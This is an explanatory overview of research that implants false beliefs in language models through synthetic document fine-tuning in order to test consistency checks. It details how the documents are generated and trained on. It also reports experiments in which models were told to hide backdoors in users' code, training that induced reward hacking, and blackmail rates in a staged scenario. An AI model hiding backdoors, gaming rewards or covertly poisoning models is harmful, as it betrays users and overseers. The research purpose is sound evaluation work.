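# Testing consistency checks with false beliefs implanted by synthetic documents

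## What an implanted false belief tests in a consistency check

A consistency check compares a language model's answers with one another, without checking whether they are true. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and they sometimes give false answers as fluently as true ones. A consistency check can expose some of these errors even when nobody knows the right answer, but it has trouble catching errors that the model makes consistently across questions.

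Researchers can make such a model deliberately with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material. In SDF, that material is a large collection of machine-written documents, often tens of thousands, that all treat a chosen statement as true. If the statement is false and the training works, the model uses it even in tasks that look nothing like the documents. Because researchers know which falsehood they implanted, they can then test whether a consistency check finds it.

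### Comparing answers when nobody can verify them

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studies cases where an overseer has no correct answer to compare with the model's. Chess programs play so far above human level that people can see who won but not which moves were mistakes. Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 yet. When a court keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicted that he would reoffend, nobody ever learns whether he would have. In each case, the overseer can still ask the model several questions and check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

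The simplest check asks a model the same question twice. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the two answers can differ, and if a model gives two different years for the same battle, at least one is wrong. A slightly stronger check rewords the question. For example, Fluri and colleagues ask how likely it is that the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% by 2035, then ask again in different words, and the two probabilities should match.

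Related questions make more checks possible, because their answers differ but still constrain one another. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to one. The predicted world record time for the men's 100 metres cannot be higher for a later year than for an earlier one.

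All of these comparisons share one form, which Fluri and colleagues wrote down. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which may be unknown. A consistency rule pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q among answers, such that if P holds for the questions, Q must hold for their true answers. Let f be the model, and suppose that P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds but Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) fails. Q would hold if all the model's answers were true, so at least one is false, but the overseer does not learn which.

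GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, often broke such rules. Its probabilities missed by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the pairs that asked about an event and its opposite, and on 58.8% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule, which relates four probabilities about two events. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so these rates are out of date, but a side experiment still illustrates how a model can get better at passing one check without its beliefs becoming any sounder. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question first and answer both together, the rate of these large misses fell to 2.9% on the opposite-question check. On Bayes' rule it rose to 68.6%. With only 51 sets of questions, that rise may well be noise, but there was no sign of improvement.

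### Agreement without truth

If a model's answers break a consistency rule, at least one of them is false, but answers that follow the rule are not necessarily true. Suppose a model says to bake a cake at 450°F and, when asked in Celsius, says 232°C. The usual setting is 350°F, or 177°C, so both answers are wrong, but they agree because the model converted the temperature correctly. Fluri and colleagues list among the limits of their method that finding no violations does not show that there are no errors.

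Agreement could still be decent evidence in practice if wrong answers tend to vary and true answers do not. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how far that holds for repeated questions. They took a model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question, sampled fifteen more answers at random, and tested whether all sixteen meant the same thing. They called a wrong answer that came back every time a self-consistent error. They also tried several ways of detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they vary.

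The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

Part of that collapse follows from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as self-consistent only if its samples agree, so a method that measures disagreement has almost nothing to measure. The sorting does not explain the trend with model size, which is more worrying. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from the smallest to about 70 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Repeating the question therefore catches a smaller share of larger models' errors.

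These ordinary errors, however, make a poor test of the stronger checks. Tan and colleagues had an answer key, which an overseer in the situations above does not have. Even with a key, sixteen identical answers to one question don't show how the model would answer related questions. A model may name the wrong capital of a country every time and still place the parliament in the right city, and a check built on related questions would catch that. But if the model also places the parliament, the embassies and the main airport in the same wrong city, the check would miss the error. When a check finds nothing, the tester cannot easily tell whether the questions were poor or the model's related answers all fit the error.

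The second kind of false belief is a coherent falsehood, meaning that the model's answers to related questions agree with it and with one another. To test whether a check can detect coherent falsehoods, a tester needs a set of examples and some knowledge of where they came from. Tan and colleagues could only guess at what caused the self-consistent errors they studied. They thought the errors might have come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, and they suggested controlled experiments.

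### A falsehood the tester put there

SDF makes that kind of control possible. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model writes documents that refer to a chosen statement, and the model under study then trains on them as if they were more of its original training text. One of the paper's false statements was a set of bad baking tips, including baking at 450°F instead of 350°F and using frozen butter instead of room-temperature butter. The cake has since become a common example in this research. Here, the implanted fact is the statement the documents teach, that cakes bake at 450°F, and the reference fact is the true statement it is meant to replace, that they bake at 350°F.

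When a model has an implanted false belief, the tester knows the truth and can tell whether the check missed something. The tester also knows what the model learned, because the documents all come from one written description of a world where cakes bake at 450°F. From that description, the tester can work out which other answers should change, such as how quickly a bakery wears out its ovens, and ask about those.

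Researchers can also ask the unedited model the same questions. If it contradicts itself in the same places, the cake training did not cause the contradictions. The comparison also helps show whether the model already held the belief before the training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false versions of news events that took place after their model's training data ended. The unedited model often favored the false versions anyway, because the researchers had picked surprising events, and versions in which those events did not happen seemed more likely.

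The check itself uses none of this knowledge, because a check that looked up the right baking temperature would no longer be a consistency check. The tester uses the truth only afterwards, to score the result.

Suppose the check consists of three short questions about the cake. These are some of the ways the answers could come out:

| Model | Oven setting in °F | Oven setting in °C | Is 350°F hot enough? | Result of the check |
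|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 350 | 177 | Yes | No contradiction, and the answers are true |
| SDF, fact half learned | 450 | 177 | Yes | Contradiction |
| SDF, fact fully worked in | 450 | 232 | No, too cool | No contradiction, and the answers are false |

The first and last rows look equally good to anyone who doesn't know the truth. In the last row, the check has missed a false belief, and the share of false beliefs it misses in this way is its miss rate. In the middle row, the check found a real contradiction, but it may have succeeded only because the training didn't fully implant the belief. Catching a half-learned falsehood is little evidence that the check can catch a coherent one. The tester therefore has to measure how firmly the model holds the implanted fact, preferably with questions that are not part of the check, before drawing much from the result.

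### What counts as belief

Wang and colleagues "loosely" define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, and they add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, similarly say that a model believes something to mean that it behaves as if it does.

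By this definition, belief comes in degrees. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve a physics problem, but when given descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the correct one. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They check whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally the way it represents true statements.

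If a model acted on the implanted fact in every context, and the fact conflicted with nothing else it had learned, the behavioural definition would guarantee that it passed a consistency check. Real models fall short of this, and experiments are needed to show by how much, for which facts and under which questions. The cake model still has what it learned from ordinary text about sugar, eggs and browning, and no set of documents can rewrite all of it. It could therefore score well on belief in the 450°F cake and still contradict itself on a related point.

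A model's behaviour also doesn't show what produced it. As Sutradhar and Roger point out, a model can learn to say that it believes something, and the reasoning it writes out may not be what led to its answer. A model that only pretends to believe the false claim about baking a cake at 450°F can give the same replies as one that believes it. This difference may not matter much when testing whether the check catches false answers, but it matters a good deal if the implanted belief is meant to stand in for an error that a model picked up by accident.

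An implanted belief may also be an imperfect stand-in for a misconception from ordinary training because implanting it leaves traces in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of several SDF models, including the cake model, with those of the models they came from, and finds traces of what the training was about. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, but it also changed how strongly the model held the false fact. Ordinary training might not leave such traces when it produces a misconception.

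The training can also affect other topics. *Propensities Please* (2026) sums up earlier work as finding that SDF usually does little harm to a model's general capabilities, and Sutradhar and Roger found no drop beyond noise on three standard benchmarks. But when they asked models whether various things were real or fictional, models trained by SDF on a single false fact had lost much of the original model's ability to tell the two apart. Such a model might contradict itself on subjects unrelated to cake. A tester who counted those contradictions would credit the check with finding the implanted falsehood when it had not tested it.

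### Where the method came from

Researchers first built document pipelines of this kind for experiments on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based theirs largely on work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024 and Samuel Marks and colleagues in early 2025. Related work on Claude showed that training on documents can change a model's behavior as well as its factual answers. In preliminary experiments, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its training rewards but never demonstrated it. The models then exploited such flaws more, or in some versions less.

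In April 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how well beliefs of varying plausibility could be implanted in a model. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with stating the false fact in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly. They found that only SDF often produced beliefs that both spread to related tasks and held up when challenged, though beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world stayed brittle.

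According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), Anthropic now aligns Claude partly through SDF on documents consistent with its constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. These documents do not teach false facts. In one experiment, training on a large set of them, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut a model's rate of blackmail in a staged scenario from 65% to 19%.

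## Choosing the false fact, writing the documents and training the model

A consistency check can expose a false belief only if the belief conflicts with another answer the model gives. The choice of false fact therefore affects the test before training begins. For example, little else a model knows will contradict a false belief that a country gave up on joining a trade bloc last month. But almost any sum will contradict the belief that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, which is one of the false facts Slocum and colleagues tried to implant.

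### Four classes of false fact

Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts into four classes, roughly by how hard they expected each one to be to implant:

| Class | Example of an implanted fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data, which ends before the event |
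| Before-cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf, a breakaway tour, in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The further down this table a fact is, the more of the model's other knowledge it tends to contradict. For example, a false inverse cube law of gravity would change how the length of a planet's year depends on its distance from the Sun. Under the true inverse square law, T² ∝ r³, where T is the planet's year and r is its distance from the Sun. Under an inverse cube law, the pull on a planet of mass m is proportional to m/r³. A circular orbit at speed v requires a force of mv²/r, so v is proportional to 1/r, and T = 2πr/v is proportional to r². Mars is about 1.52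 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the Earth's year keeps its length, the false law gives Mars a year of about 2.3 Earth years instead of the real 1.9 or so. The real figure probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so a tester who asks for both the law and the length of the Martian year has a good chance of getting two inconsistent answers.

The Indonesian withdrawal has few consequences of this kind, and the model never read about what really happened. If it contradicts itself on the subject, the contradiction probably comes from the new documents or from details it made up. Models also often decline to answer questions about an event because it happened after their training data ended, which leaves a consistency check with fewer answers to compare. In one of the paper's tests, the unedited model declined for this reason about half the time and the SDF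 models about a fifth of the time.

The classes are only a rough guide to how much else a false fact contradicts. Of the paper's 24 false facts, nine are egregious and each of the other classes has five. The egregious ones include the claims that cakes should be baked at 450°F and that Western intelligence services made up the Berlin Wall. The cake claim contradicts a great many recipes but is compatible with most of physics and history, whereas the Berlin Wall claim contradicts 28 years of European politics. A tester has to work out which other answers each false fact affects.

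Researchers can measure a false fact's plausibility before writing any documents. Slocum and colleagues first asked the unedited model to rate each false fact on a scale from impossible to true, but the ratings predicted rather poorly how well training would implant the fact. They got better predictions from the probability the unedited model gave to the false option in two-option questions. On most of their measures of belief, a simple curve fitted to that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts (r² near 0.6).

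Egregious facts are harder to implant, so the model is more likely to have learned them only partly, and they contradict more of its earlier training. Both effects make contradictions easier to find. A check that works on cubic gravity could still miss every false news event, so a tester needs facts from several classes and a separate score for each class. Sutradhar and Roger built a large enough set, with 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, balanced across the four classes. They stored each one with a matching true statement, which a tester needs as the reference fact.

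### A world in which the fact is true

Slocum and colleagues base their thousands of documents on a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the implanted fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and possible consequences, which keeps the documents from contradicting one another about what follows from the fact. If the writer knew only that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one document might leave the Earth's year at 365 days and the next might shorten it, and the model would then learn that the new law is compatible with both.

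One of their subtle false facts is that stock traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. In its universe context, a Dr. Elena Marconi discovered the effect in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades then found orders bunching at 23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8% of recent price moves, and brain scans showed why such prices "feel right" to people. The pattern in this world also grows stronger as more people notice it, which answers the objection that traders would exploit it until it disappeared.

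When the universe context leaves questions unanswered, the model has to rely on its earlier training or invent an answer, so a tester looking for contradictions should ask those questions.

The description also has to be consistent with itself. Another subtle fact concerns how fast the bedrock of Antarctica would rise if the ice sheet collapsed. In the paper's summary, it rises at 15 metres a year, and 85% of a total rise of 500 to 550 metres happens within 25 years. But 25 years at 15 metres a year makes 375 metres, and 85% of the total is at least 425 metres. A check that asked for all of these numbers could find a contradiction introduced by the people or model that wrote the description. Finding it would not show how well the check detects false beliefs.

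Some false facts may not allow a consistent world. Sutradhar and Roger remark, without giving figures, that most of the single-fact models they used as teachers for another model could not support an internally consistent universe context. If this is common, some implanted facts will never become coherent falsehoods, however many documents a tester writes.

### From the description to the documents

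Slocum and colleagues use a language model to turn the universe context into documents in stages. The model first lists types of document that might refer to the fact, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then comes up with specific ideas for each type. For the cake, one idea might be a trade magazine article on why bakeries replace their ovens so often. Finally, it writes the documents, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Without this planning, a model asked for tens of thousands of documents tends to repeat the same few.

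In a final step, a model criticises each document and revises it. This removes placeholders left in place of names, vague passages and details that contradict the universe context. One round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, but a second left it unchanged or weakened it slightly.

Sutradhar and Roger plan the variety more explicitly. They cross eighteen document types with six styles, from encyclopedic to casual, and three lengths. Some documents state the false fact outright or elaborate on it, while others assume it as background or mention it only in passing. The last editing pass removes hedges and any allusion to the true fact. One reference to 350°F would probably do little harm among thousands of documents. But if many articles explained that bakers used to believe in 350°F, the model might keep both temperatures and bring up 350°F whenever a question hinted at it.

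### Keeping the fact in its place

If a model trains on these documents alone, it starts to bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. One of the 24 facts is that advisers to the US drug regulator, the FDA, voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In reality, the drug's approval was contested and its maker later withdrew it. If someone asks such a model a general question about how the FDA assesses drugs for rare diseases, it may talk about Relyvrio and its remarkable trial results.

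Slocum and colleagues use two measures against this. They mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that half of what the model reads is about other things. They also put a short made-up marker in front of every synthetic document and leave the marker out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. If a document consists of tokens x₁ to xₙ and the first k of them are the marker, the loss is

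L = −∑ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = k + 1 to n,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The model reads the marker but gets no practice in writing it. It learns that text after the marker tends to be about cakes, and because no ordinary user types the marker, the habit of bringing up cakes mostly stays switched off. The content of the documents still affects what the model answers when someone asks about baking.

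The researchers tested these choices by undoing them one at a time. Without the web pages, the model mentioned the implanted fact more often in unrelated answers. When they kept the marker but also trained the model to write it, the model believed the fact less, most clearly on questions about the fact's consequences. They also tried alternatives with a similar purpose, such as masking the first third of every document, but some of these weakened the belief. Training on 8,000 synthetic documents instead of the usual 40,000 made the model mention the fact much less and believe it less.

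A model that keeps bringing up its implanted fact would distort a test of a consistency check. Every unprompted remark about hot ovens gives it another chance to contradict itself, and someone looking for the falsehood would hardly need the check. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on something false and asked them to guess what it was. Models trained without the marker and the web pages sometimes named the implanted subject. They did so about as often when told that the new information was true, so they had picked up that the subject was prominent but had apparently not noticed that the fact was false. Models trained with both the marker and the web pages could almost never name the subject.

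Models still often revealed the implanted fact when the researchers asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text did, presumably because the facts were surprising to the model that wrote them. Slocum and colleagues advise checking for such words when writing documents, since a real misconception would not be marked as surprising.

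### Training the model

The model under study is usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with about 70 billion weights that Meta had already trained to answer as a chatbot. Slocum and colleagues train it on the mixed documents with the loss above, as though they were continuing its original training. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. The model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and training changes only B and A. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a full update would change about 67 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 64, the value the researchers normally used, changes about one million.

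The saving matters because each of the 24 facts gets its own model. With one falsehood per model, a tester who finds a contradiction doesn't have to work out which of several implanted facts caused it. The small correction also seems to be enough. Even r = 1 produced strong belief after ten passes through the documents, although after one pass it did much worse than r = 64. Writing the 20 million tokens of documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, two small commercial models of the time.

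Synthetic chats can replace the documents. The researchers wrote chats in which a user asks about baking and the assistant recommends 450°F. In ordinary chatbot training, the model learns only from the assistant's side of the conversation, and training this way implanted the fact less well. When the model trained on both sides, the chats worked about as well as the documents. Chats are useful when a company lets outsiders fine-tune its model only on chats, as the researchers found with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

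### What makes the false fact take hold

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents matter by starting with a deliberately poor set. The documents were vague about the implanted fact, contradicted the universe context in places and had unfilled placeholders. A language model then revised them with a different goal each time. Belief rose substantially when the revisions made the documents consistent with the universe context, or made them state the fact more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic raised belief much less.

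Credible sources made no clear difference either. The model's belief stayed about the same when the researchers replaced every person and institution in the finished documents with famous ones, then with believable invented ones, and finally removed them all. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, especially one in which the model reads the true and false universe contexts side by side and decides which is more likely. But that rewriting also made the documents blander and changed much else, so it is hard to tell which change lowered belief.

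Variety among the documents affected some tests more than others. The researchers held the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them, starting from plain paraphrases of the universe context. The paraphrases did nearly as well as the full range of documents on direct questions about the fact, but more variety helped a great deal on tasks that required the model to use the fact or reason from it. A tester who trained a model on paraphrases and then asked only for the oven temperature would think the model firmly held the false belief. The model might still describe a bakery whose ovens run at 350°F, and a consistency check would easily catch the contradiction.

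The researchers put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false statements, and another described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". These notices reduced belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. The unedited model could recognise such documents as false when asked, and it rated many of the documents without warnings as plainly machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers.

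An instruction to pretend did prevent the belief. The researchers trained a model on chats that began by stating the false facts and telling the model to treat them as true during the conversation. When they removed the instruction, the model went back to the truth, even when the false facts were plausible. They guess that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents prevented the belief less completely.

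In these experiments, it mattered most that the documents agreed with one another, stated the same fact clearly and applied it in many different settings. Signs that a careful human reader would use to judge whether a document is true, such as who wrote it or a notice that it is fake, mattered far less. The method works by making the training text coherent, and a consistency check tests the model's answers for coherence. More successful training therefore leaves fewer contradictions for the check to detect.

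Even coherent documents leave some of the model's older knowledge in place, because the universe context for cubic gravity can't cover every fact in astronomy. Most of the evidence about what makes documents effective comes from Llama, the model the researchers used to develop the method, and other model families may respond somewhat differently.

### How much false text it takes

The number of documents needed depends on the fact. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, results on direct questions were already good for subtle and before-cutoff facts. Results for egregious facts kept improving with more documents.

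When the researchers held the amount of training constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents weakened belief in plausible facts only slightly, but it weakened belief in egregious facts more. One egregious fact was an invented programming custom in which reviewers skip any code below a comment saying "ignore below". Belief in it on open questions was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000. Using too few different documents for an implausible fact could therefore leave the model only partly believing it, which would make the consistency check look better than it is.

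These experiments varied the amount of false text but did not combine it with text that states the truth. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came closer to doing so in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained four small Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples contained a false answer. The false facts were short general-knowledge claims without a universe context, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck, or that the striped animal related to the horse is an okapi. Each appeared in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and academic prose.

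When 10% of the examples were false, the models gave the false answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most of them gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% and above the rate was between 79% and 91%. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The model with three billion weights was the most resistant, while the largest had the highest rate when nearly all the text was false. Unclear answers became rarer as the share of false text rose, falling from 35% to 15% in the three-billion-weight model, so the models were mostly adopting the false answer and not just getting confused.

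The low end of that range is hard to interpret. All four mixtures contained false text, and a small model gets some trivia wrong even without training on false text, so part of the 21% to 28% may not come from the training. The shares also don't carry over directly to SDF. The mixture that Slocum and colleagues use is also half synthetic, but the other half is ordinary web pages, few of which mention how hot an oven should be. Churina and colleagues prepared a true and a false version of each fact, and if the clean part of their mixture came from the true versions, as seems likely, their models were trained on contradictory accounts of the same facts.

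That situation may be more interesting for a consistency check, because the answers depended on how the question was worded. In examples the researchers examined closely, a model trained with only 10% false text already gave the false answer when it had to complete a sentence or reply in a fixed data format. When asked directly, or in a paraphrase of the direct question, it gave the true answer until all the text was false. At the levels in between, the same model would answer the same question differently in different formats, which even a simple check should catch. The documents for SDF all support the false answer, so a check can't rely on finding such easy disagreements there.

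### A persuasive prompt or a direct edit

Slocum and colleagues compare SDF, which takes a lot of text for each belief, with two quicker methods.

The simplest method is to state the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. To give this method a fair chance, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twenty prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that produced the most belief in the test with the two universe contexts. They also tried pasting the false universe context into the prompt, which did worse. Another variant added twenty example exchanges. In eight, the answers treated the false fact as true, and in the other twelve, they were true answers on other subjects. This variant came second to the best of the twenty prompts.

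Stating the false fact in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so they still encode the true fact. A prompted model can apply the falsehood widely and then drop it when challenged. This makes it a useful intermediate case for a consistency check, because its answers agree at first but may contradict each other when the questions become more pointed.

The other method edits the weights directly, using a technique called AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit changes the link between a subject, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, and an object, such as 350°F. It treats a weight matrix W as a kind of lookup table in which an activation k stands for the subject and Wk leads to the object. It then solves for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v, where v is the activation that leads to 450°F. To preserve other knowledge, it also requires ΔK = 0, where the columns of K are activations from a large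 sample of Wikipedia text, so the edited matrix gives the same output as before for those activations.

AlphaEdit suits a fact that fits into one short sentence. To implant a whole universe context, the researchers had to break it into single statements, each with a subject and an object. If a statement said only that "the amendment" had passed by 52% to 48%, the model couldn't connect it with the 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, one of the before-cutoff facts. If it spelled out the circumstances, the activation for the subject reflected all the extra words and the edit became unreliable. Writing more versions of each statement didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit often implanted only one part or one consequence of a fact.

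An edited model is therefore a poor stand-in for a model that believes a coherent falsehood, but it could serve as an easy test that any useful check should pass. If a check misses the inconsistencies in an edited model's beliefs, the tester can fix the questions before moving on to the harder SDF models.

Sutradhar and Roger have tried to make SDF work without training a new model for each false fact. They train a single model on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact in a tag in front of each document. After training, a user can put a new false fact in the tag, and the model will often treat it as something it knows. They tested Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on simple questions about facts it had never trained on. It answered in line with the tag 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts. A tester could therefore test a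 check on hundreds of falsehoods without training hundreds of models. However, the beliefs are weaker than those from ordinary SDF when someone challenges them, and the model can see the tag and sometimes cites it as the source, which a model with a real misconception could not do.

### Side effects

SDF can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact. The documents don't look like conversations, and a chatbot trained on thousands of them can get worse at ending its answers. It replies sensibly, then continues with random words or something that looks like another training document. How often this happens varies a lot between models. Some models also score lower on tests of general knowledge and instruction following, though Sutradhar and Roger found no drop on the three benchmarks they used.

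An automatic grader can count gibberish as a contradiction. If the first sentence of an answer puts the oven at 450°F and the runaway text after it contains a recipe at 350°F, the grader may report an inconsistency that is due more to the model's failure to stop than to its beliefs. A tester should remove such answers or count them separately.

The damage to a model's sense of what is real is harder to notice. Sutradhar and Roger measured it with a test they took from Nutter and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Grafting*. The tester asks whether something is real or fictional, supplies the first words of the answer, "It is", and reads off the probabilities of the next word. For a thing e, the model's probability that it is real is

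p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

The researchers invented 24 things and paired each with a real thing of the same kind. For example, they paired orrenite, an invented mineral, with olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy River. Their score is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that can't tell them apart scores 0.

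The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938, while 25 SDF models, each trained on one false fact, averaged 0.620. The score fell because the average p(e) for invented things rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The average for real things also rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. With famous fictions such as Hogwarts and Gotham, the score fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925.

A likely reason is that the synthetic documents are full of people, institutes and discoveries that don't exist, all described confidently. Training on enough of them may make a model more likely to accept any unfamiliar name. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained with tagged facts still scored 0.842 on the invented things. Its training also included ordinary questions answered by the original model and documents about true facts. These may have protected it, but it differed from the single-fact models in other ways too.

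Comparing the model with its unedited version doesn't separate the effect of the false belief from the effect of the training. A better comparison would be a model trained the same way on documents about a true fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts with the same pipeline for another experiment, so such a control is practical. Contradictions that appear in both trained models come from the training, and the tester can leave them out when judging whether the check detected the false belief.

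## Telling belief from playing along

If an unedited chatbot is told to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F, its answers can agree with one another enough to pass a consistency check. Without the instruction, it answers 350°F again.

An SDF model might similarly be playing along, which could distort the test in either direction. If it keeps up the pretense, the tester records that the check missed a false belief, even though the model never held one. If it drops the pretense partway through, the check finds a contradiction that a real believer might not have produced, making the check look more effective than it is. The tester therefore measures belief before running the check.

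According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Chalmers distinguishes a model that plays a role from one that has realised it, which roughly means the model has taken on the role's beliefs as its own. Other researchers the paper cites think a chatbot is always playing some character, usually a helpful assistant. On that view, the tester wants to know whether the usual assistant now believes that cakes bake at 450°F, or whether the model has switched to another character who does.

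A tester who knows what the documents said still has to check whether the model believes it or is playing along. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether SDF has worked with essentially the same methods they would use to check for any belief in any model. It also suggests that whether a belief holds up across contexts depends more on what the belief is about than on how the model acquired it. A tester therefore can't assume that a method that worked for the belief about cake will work for the one about gravity.

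### Four direct measures

Wang and colleagues write two universe contexts for each test, one for the implanted fact and one for the reference fact, and generate four kinds of question from the pair. For the cake, they might look like this:

| Measure | What the model sees | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | A question about oven temperature with four options, which may not include 350°F | It picks 450°F |
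| Multiple-choice distinguish | A similar question with both 350°F and 450°F among the options | It picks 450°F |
| Open-ended belief | A request for advice on baking a vanilla cake | A grading model finds the advice closer to the false version |
| Generative distinguish | Both universe contexts, and a request to reason about which is more likely to be true | It settles on the false one |

The score for the open-ended questions is the implanted belief rate, the share of graded responses that fit the implanted fact better than the reference fact.

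The knowledge questions are the easiest to pass without believing the implanted fact. If 350°F isn't among the options, a model that still thinks cakes bake at that temperature may pick 450°F because the wording hints at it. Unedited models often scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to such hints. The generative distinguish test is the hardest to pass, because the model is shown the true version and has room to reason.

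The main tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and three classes of false fact. One after-cutoff fact was that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway, when the real project was the $500 billion Stargate. One before-cutoff fact was that twelve nations were bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The egregious facts included the cake and cubic gravity. In every class, the trained models tended to pick the implanted option over the true one, and their open-ended answers followed the implanted fact. Generative distinguish scores were highest for after-cutoff facts, lower for before-cutoff facts and lowest for egregious ones.

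More capable models were not noticeably harder to convince. Belief in the egregious facts stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku to 3.5 Sonnet. All three are old models, and Wang and colleagues warn that more advanced models may find ways to recover the truth.

A model can also act on an implanted fact that it rejects when comparing it with the true version. One such fact was the invented custom that code reviewers skip anything below an "ignore below" comment. The researchers told a model trained on this custom to hide backdoors (secret weaknesses) in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes put such comments in its code, even though its generative distinguish score for the custom was close to zero. An unedited model did the same when the researchers put the custom in its system prompt, so a model evidently needs very little belief in a fact to use it.

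An unedited model also did surprisingly well on the four measures when Wang and colleagues put the false universe context in its system prompt. It scored at least as well as SDF on plausible facts and much worse on egregious ones. The result on egregious facts could count in SDF's favour, but the measures may be at fault if a model scores as a believer merely because it has just read a claim in its prompt.

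### The honey experiment

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* takes the second view. This post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, argues that a fact in the system prompt doesn't produce the kind of belief researchers care about, so any measure on which the prompted model scores high has given a false positive.

The author repeated part of the experiment with a new false fact, that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. In reality, the sugar helps preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 10,000 documents, plus 50 questions for each of the four measures, and the author trained Llama 3.3 70B on three passes through the documents. Before this training, the model scored almost 0% on every measure. Afterwards it scored 60%, 48%, 78% and 52%, not far from what the author estimated from Wang and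 colleagues' charts for egregious facts. By the standards of the original experiment, SDF had worked fairly well.

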